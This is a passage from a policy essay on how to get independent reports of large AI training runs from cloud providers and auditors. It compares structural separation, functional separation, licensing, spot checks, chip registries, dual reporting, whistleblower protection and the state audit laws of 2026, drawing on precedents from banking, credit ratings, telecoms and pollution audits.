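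A compute threshold could have the same effect. A cloud that wanted to help a customer stay below 10²⁶ operations could lower its estimate by about 12% without inventing a figure, by assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed instead of 34%. Researchers found the clustering in cars and factories because they had thousands of readings to plot. There may be only a few dozen training runs a year near a frontier threshold, too few for a suspicious pattern to stand out, so an authority would have to check individual reports against the clouds' underlying records.

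### A third rating agency

Credit rating agencies resemble cloud providers more closely than car inspectors do, in that a few large firms serve large companies that repeatedly hire them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, and politicians and regulators often called for more competition. Then a third agency, Fitch, won a substantial share. In most of this market, the borrowing company pays for its own rating.

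Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied ratings as Fitch's market share grew and found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where that share was larger. Higher ratings could have meant that companies had become safer, so they also checked how informative the ratings were. Ratings corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded and had become worse at predicting which companies would default. Both findings suggest that rating quality fell, although Becker and Milbourn offer several possible explanations.

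The weak point in this evidence is that Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the corporate bond market to address this problem. It found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The paper presents this as support for the rival view that agencies protect their reputations rather than inflate ratings to win business.

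Later work on government credit ratings has found mixed results. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and adds a fourth agency, DBRS. Ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did, even though DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient. A lenient newcomer therefore doesn't always make the other agencies more lenient. The study also found that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

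Credit ratings are opinions about the future, so an agency can defend a generous one for years before anyone can show it was wrong. A cloud provider's judgement that a customer's work is harmless could be equally hard to disprove. But investors use ratings every day and can learn to distrust an agency, whereas cloud providers would report to an authority in confidence. The market could not punish them for careless reports, so concern for their reputation would do less to keep them honest than it may have done for rating agencies. On this evidence, a regulator can't predict whether breaking up the cloud providers would make their judgements worse.

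### A bank that chose not to look

Banks are the closest precedent for know-your-customer duties, but it is hard to measure how reliably they report criminal accounts overall, because nobody has a complete list of those accounts to compare with the reports. In Gujarat, by contrast, an engineer could check a pollution reading by repeating it. Prosecutions make large banking failures public and can show how a system broke down, but not how often this happens.

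The largest American case concerns TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. According to the US Justice Department, the bank deliberately left all domestic automated transfers, most cheques and many other types of transaction out of its monitoring system. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, one of them with the help of five employees.

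TD Bank's staff did notice the laundering. One manager wrote to another about a large scheme, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL" (Fortune, 2024). The published accounts of the case don't suggest that the bank owned any part of the laundering networks or depended on them for a significant share of its income. Attorney General Merrick Garland said at his press conference that the bank had put profits ahead of compliance to keep its costs down (*NJ's TD Bank pleads guilty to US charges, will pay $3 billion*).

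A neutral cloud could fail in the same way. The condition for when a cloud would report a customer applies only once the cloud has discovered a reportable run. TD Bank mostly avoided deciding whether to report because it didn't monitor the transactions. A cloud with no stake in any developer still has to pay for ownership checks, measurements and people to investigate alarms, and it earns nothing from them. If the law punishes a cloud only for what it knew, looking less carefully can even reduce its legal risk.

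Cloud providers should have less reason than banks to cite cost as an excuse for not monitoring large customers. Few customers rent chips on a frontier scale, whereas a big bank processes enormous numbers of payments for millions of people. The danger is greater with smaller accounts, because a customer might divide its work among many ordinary accounts that the provider has decided aren't worth monitoring. TD Bank's monitoring had a similar gap, since it left out whole types of transaction regardless of who made them.

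Supervisors were also slow to close the gap. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that TD Bank had lacked an effective programme every day from 1 January 2014 to 31 October 2023. For the first time, prosecutors sought the legal maximum of $500,000 per day, which came to about $1.8 billion over 3,591 days. Other agencies' penalties brought the total to roughly $3 billion, several times what the three networks had moved.

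A fine that grows daily is large if the authority eventually collects it, but for almost ten years TD Bank could reasonably have thought that it never would. In the reporting condition, the penalty was high, but the bank probably thought discovery was unlikely. The authorities let the bank stay open and customers keep their accounts, but they appointed an independent monitor and capped the bank's assets, which limited its growth. That is one way to discipline a company too important to shut down, and it didn't require splitting the bank from any other business.

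## Independent reporting without a break-up

A government could add an outside check on cloud providers without changing who owns them, as prosecutors did with TD Bank. A cloud provider can have four kinds of stake in a customer: a competing model, shares in the customer, dependence on the customer's payments, or finance from a shared supplier. The government's options differ in which of these they weaken. Even Ramzanali lists structural separation, neutrality rules and know-your-customer duties separately in his blueprint, so Congress could pass the neutrality rules and know-your-customer duties without structural separation.

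Some economists would stop well short of separation. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, want authorities to monitor partnerships between clouds and AI start-ups, especially their exclusivity clauses, without blocking them outright. (Amazon and Microsoft gave support or input to this paper too.) Meyers and Bourreau base their case on efficiency and investment, whereas oversight depends on whether an authority can trust reports from a cloud provider that keeps its stakes in AI start-ups.

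### Separate managers under one owner

Under functional separation, Google would keep both its cloud and Gemini, but the cloud would have its own managers, accounts and information systems. The Gemini team would rent chips under an internal contract, and the cloud would record and report its use as it would any outside customer's. No new company would appear on the regulator's list. The same shareholders would still profit from both businesses, but the person signing the cloud's report would no longer work for the person training the model.

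Britain tried this with telephone lines. BT, the former state monopoly, owned the local network that its rivals needed to reach their customers. In 2005 it avoided an investigation that could have led to its break-up by giving legally binding undertakings to Ofcom, the telecoms regulator. In January 2006 BT opened a division called Openreach to run the local network. Openreach had to offer rivals the same products as BT's own retail business, at the same prices and through the same ordering systems. A board of mostly independent members checked that it complied.

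Rivals connected several million homes over BT's lines in the next few years, although lower wholesale prices helped too. But in February 2016 Ofcom concluded that Openreach still had an incentive to favour BT over its competitors, because BT's management controlled Openreach's strategy and budget. The undertakings governed how Openreach sold its existing products and had much less effect on what it chose to build. Ofcom considered full separation, but preferred to make Openreach a separate company that BT would still own, which it expected to be quicker and less disruptive. BT agreed in March 2017, and the new company got its own staff and a board with a majority of independent directors.

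That same month, Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had underpaid compensation to other telecoms companies for installing business lines late. Openreach had misused a contract term that let it assume a customer's consent to a later date. A fully independent Openreach would have had the same incentive to do this, because it would also have saved money.

Ofcom set up a unit to monitor the new arrangement, and the unit has generally found in its reports that Openreach makes decisions more independently and consults BT's rivals more. Openreach's full-fibre network grew from roughly half a million premises in early 2018 to more than ten million in 2023, though competition from new network builders probably contributed.

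This is encouraging evidence about fair access but weaker evidence about honest reporting. BT's rivals knew when Openreach served them badly, and they had the money and a reason to complain. If Google's cloud left a Gemini training run out of its reports, no customer would wait longer for chips or pay more, so probably nobody outside Google would notice. An authority relying on functional separation would have to find such omissions itself.

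### Licences, inspections and informants

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers need oversight themselves if they are going to screen developers, and suggest several measures that would leave ownership unchanged.

A licence would let a cloud provider rent out frontier-scale compute only while it kept proper records, checked its customers and admitted inspectors. Heim and colleagues also mention prudential regulation (rules like those that keep banks financially sound), but don't specify how it would keep cloud providers independent of their customers. A licence could cap the share of a provider's revenue that comes from one developer, much as banking regulators limit how much a bank may lend to a single borrower.

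Such a cap would reduce a cloud's dependence on one customer's payments, which structural separation leaves in place. With a 25% limit, for example, an independent Azure that earned 30% of its revenue from OpenAI would have to find other customers or turn away some of OpenAI's business. But OpenAI would then spread its work over more clouds, and the authority would have more records to combine. The cap would also be hard on new clouds, which often start with one large customer.

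Spot checks make concealment riskier. An inspector arrives without warning, picks some large customers, and compares the cloud's reports with its invoices and machine logs. In the earlier invented example, a cloud with a 20% stake gained $3 billion by staying silent, and a $5 billion fine did not outweigh that gain because discovery was too unlikely. If spot checks raised the chance of discovery above 60%, reporting would become the cheaper choice even though the cloud kept its shares.

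By the same calculation, a $5 billion fine would not deter a firm training its own model, even if the fine were certain, because that firm gained $10 billion from staying silent. Inspectors would have to find the run early enough for the authority to stop it, or the fine would have to be larger. Spot checks also require staff. Heim and colleagues suggest a central authority for AI in the Department of Commerce, and expect that government would need more capacity to carry out the checks.

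A chip registry would give the authority a record that doesn't come from the cloud provider. Manufacturers and resellers would report each sale or transfer of an advanced chip, and the authority would compare each owner's total with the clusters that owner declares. Suppose a company declares 50,000 H100s but the registry shows that it bought 80,000. At the utilisation assumed earlier, the undeclared 30,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 180 days, though the registry can't show whether they did.

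A registry covers companies that use their own chips as well as those that rent them out. The number of additional companies that would have to report depends on how far down the supply chain the registry extends. Few companies design advanced chips, but many assemble or resell servers, and a registry that left out assemblers and resellers would miss much of the chip smuggling.

Whistleblowers matter most inside an integrated firm, because no outside cloud provider reports on it. If twenty employees know about a hidden run and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 46%. If separation meant that forty people knew, the chance would be 70%. Better legal protection that doubled each employee's chance of reporting it to 6% would have about the same effect, raising the overall chance to 71% with only twenty employees.

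A new Illinois law offers some protection of this kind. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a developer may not punish covered employees who report violations or specific and substantial dangers to public safety. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who used it. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. A technician who keeps the chips running might know about an unreported run but have no protection, and an employee of an outside cloud provider would have none either.

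### Two reports on every large run

An authority could also require a developer and its cloud providers to report the same training run separately. The developer would state how much compute it used, when and where, and each provider would state how many chips it had supplied to the developer and for how long. If the reports disagreed, the authority would ask the companies why. Heim and colleagues favour using cloud providers' records to validate developers' reports. The federal rules proposed in 2024 did not fully provide for this.

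A developer would have to account for all its large jobs, so that its total should match the total its clouds report. If it declared one run of 10²⁶ operations and its clouds reported a total of 4 × 10²⁶, the difference could come from experiments or from three undeclared runs of the same size.

Dual reporting doesn't require anyone to sell a stake, and as the earlier two-reporter calculation showed, the authority learns about more runs even if the second report is imperfect. The invented industry's seven compute holders and six developers would file thirteen reports each quarter, as many as after full separation.

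Separate reports from the cloud provider and the developer work well when OpenAI uses Oracle's data centre or Anthropic uses Amazon's chips. But when Google trains Gemini on its own machines, both reports come from Google. Functional separation would help somewhat because different people would write the two reports, and a law could make each of them personally liable for a false one. Spot checks and a chip registry would still be necessary because both would work for Google.

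### The audits that states began to require in 2026

The new American laws of 2026 subject AI developers, rather than cloud providers, to outside checks. In July, the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, with a broad safety law for large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits.

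The audit requirement covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year, counting affiliates. From January 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's safety rules, which include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. The requirement applies whether the company rents its chips or owns them, so it covers Google's and Meta's use of their own chips.

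The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors in much the same way, and the audits were unreliable.

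The market for AI audits may be even worse in this respect because it will have so few clients. If three audit firms shared six developers equally, a firm that lost one client would lose half of its work under the act. Latham & Watkins expects that few firms will qualify at first, since financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack audit experience.

The state will also see less than the auditor does, because developers can redact trade secrets and security information before sending officials the report. The act gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy (DLA Piper, 2026). The penalties are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier hypothetical example, only fines in the billions led a cloud provider to report.

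Whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on the compute used to train it, including later fine-tuning, and the developer calculates that figure itself. The act's duties fall on developers, so cloud providers don't have to confirm the figure. A well-funded laboratory with no product yet would not be audited because its revenue would be too low. For such a company, a report from its cloud provider might be the only outside evidence of a large training run.

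Trade associations doubted that the audits were possible. NetChoice (2026) told legislators that the profession could not meet the demand by 2028. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that without national standards or certification, auditors would make highly subjective judgements, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. The shortage seems real, because Latham & Watkins advise clients to start looking for auditors now. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to pay for audits, supported the bill, and the House passed it 110–0.

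California has started to build an AI auditing profession without requiring anyone to use it. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state law creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bars unregistered people from selling audits of compliance with state AI rules. Auditors may not have financial, business or employment ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry.

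A companion law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for a higher, voluntary credential. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a company sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit under that law as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The company decides whether to have an audit and whom to hire. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to open the registry in 2027, earlier than the law required. He also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on placing credentialed auditors inside AI laboratories.

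### Voluntary promises by the developers

Some developers have already offered to admit outside evaluators. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

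An evaluator working inside a laboratory could learn what a model can do, which a neutral cloud provider would rarely know. But neither pledge is legally binding. Unless a government appoints the evaluators, the company will presumably choose them itself and could ask them to leave.

The White House accord has the same weakness. At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Because the accord is voluntary, each company would most likely select and pay its own auditor. Reporting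 to a board committee would give the auditor some protection from the managers it criticises, but the board also answers to shareholders who want the company's models to succeed.

### Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer

Illinois and California together already have most of what a stronger system would need. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its act. A state could put similar fees into a fund for audits and assign each developer an auditor at random from a registry like California's, so that the auditor could give a bad report without losing the client. It could also have a second team repeat some of the work. This would closely resemble the reforms that made Gujarat's audits more honest.

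Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified firms. With only three, a developer could guess which auditor it would get, and one conflict of interest would leave two to choose from. Developers would object to showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen. Illinois already lets developers ban copying and require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises, and a state that assigned auditors at random could keep those protections.

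The authority would have to supervise each audit firm too, although these firms would hold no chips and train no models. Three or four auditors would add about as many organisations to supervise as splitting up the invented industry's four integrated firms would. Auditors could also examine a developer's own data centre, which a separate cloud provider could not observe.

The Illinois audit concerns safety procedures, so an authority interested in compute would also need auditors to check chip counts, cloud invoices and logs of large jobs. If cloud providers had to send their records directly to the auditor, a developer could not edit them first.

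The table compares these measures. Legal difficulty is a rough judgement about the United States, where most of them would need new legislation.

| Measure | Independence | Added actors | Legal difficulty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full structural separation | Removes competing models and shares; dependence on payments remains | One company for each integrated firm | High: a new federal law and forced sales | None from clouds; mixed indirect evidence from tax and inspections |
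| Functional separation | Separate managers and records; the owner keeps its stakes | None | Fairly high: a new law or a negotiated settlement | Openreach from 2006: fairer access, but BT kept too much control |
| Separate company under one owner | Adds an independent board; the owner keeps its stakes | One subsidiary for each integrated firm | Fairly high, for the same reasons | Openreach since 2017: mostly favourable, but not about reporting |
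| Licensing of clouds | Could limit dependence on payments | None, apart from the licensing authority | Fairly high | Licensed banks such as TD Bank have still failed to report |
| Spot checks | Removes no stake; makes discovery more likely | Inspectors | Medium: needs powers of entry | Part of the successful package in Gujarat |
| Whistleblower protection | Removes no stake; makes secrets harder to keep | None | Low: some states already protect developers' staff | No measured effect on AI reporting |
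| Chip registry | Provides a record from outside the cloud | Chip makers and resellers | Medium | Untested for AI |
| Reports from cloud and developer | Two accounts, if they are separate companies | None | Medium: the 2024 federal proposals lapsed or stalled | Strong for Danish tax, where lying is harder |
| Auditor chosen and paid by the developer | Removes shares; dependence on payments remains | Audit firms | Low: Illinois requires it from 2028 | Poor results under Gujarat's old system |
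| Auditor assigned and paid from a fund | Removes shares and most dependence on the client | Audit firms and a fund | Medium: could build on state laws | Good results in Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on who appoints them | Evaluators | Low while voluntary | None yet |
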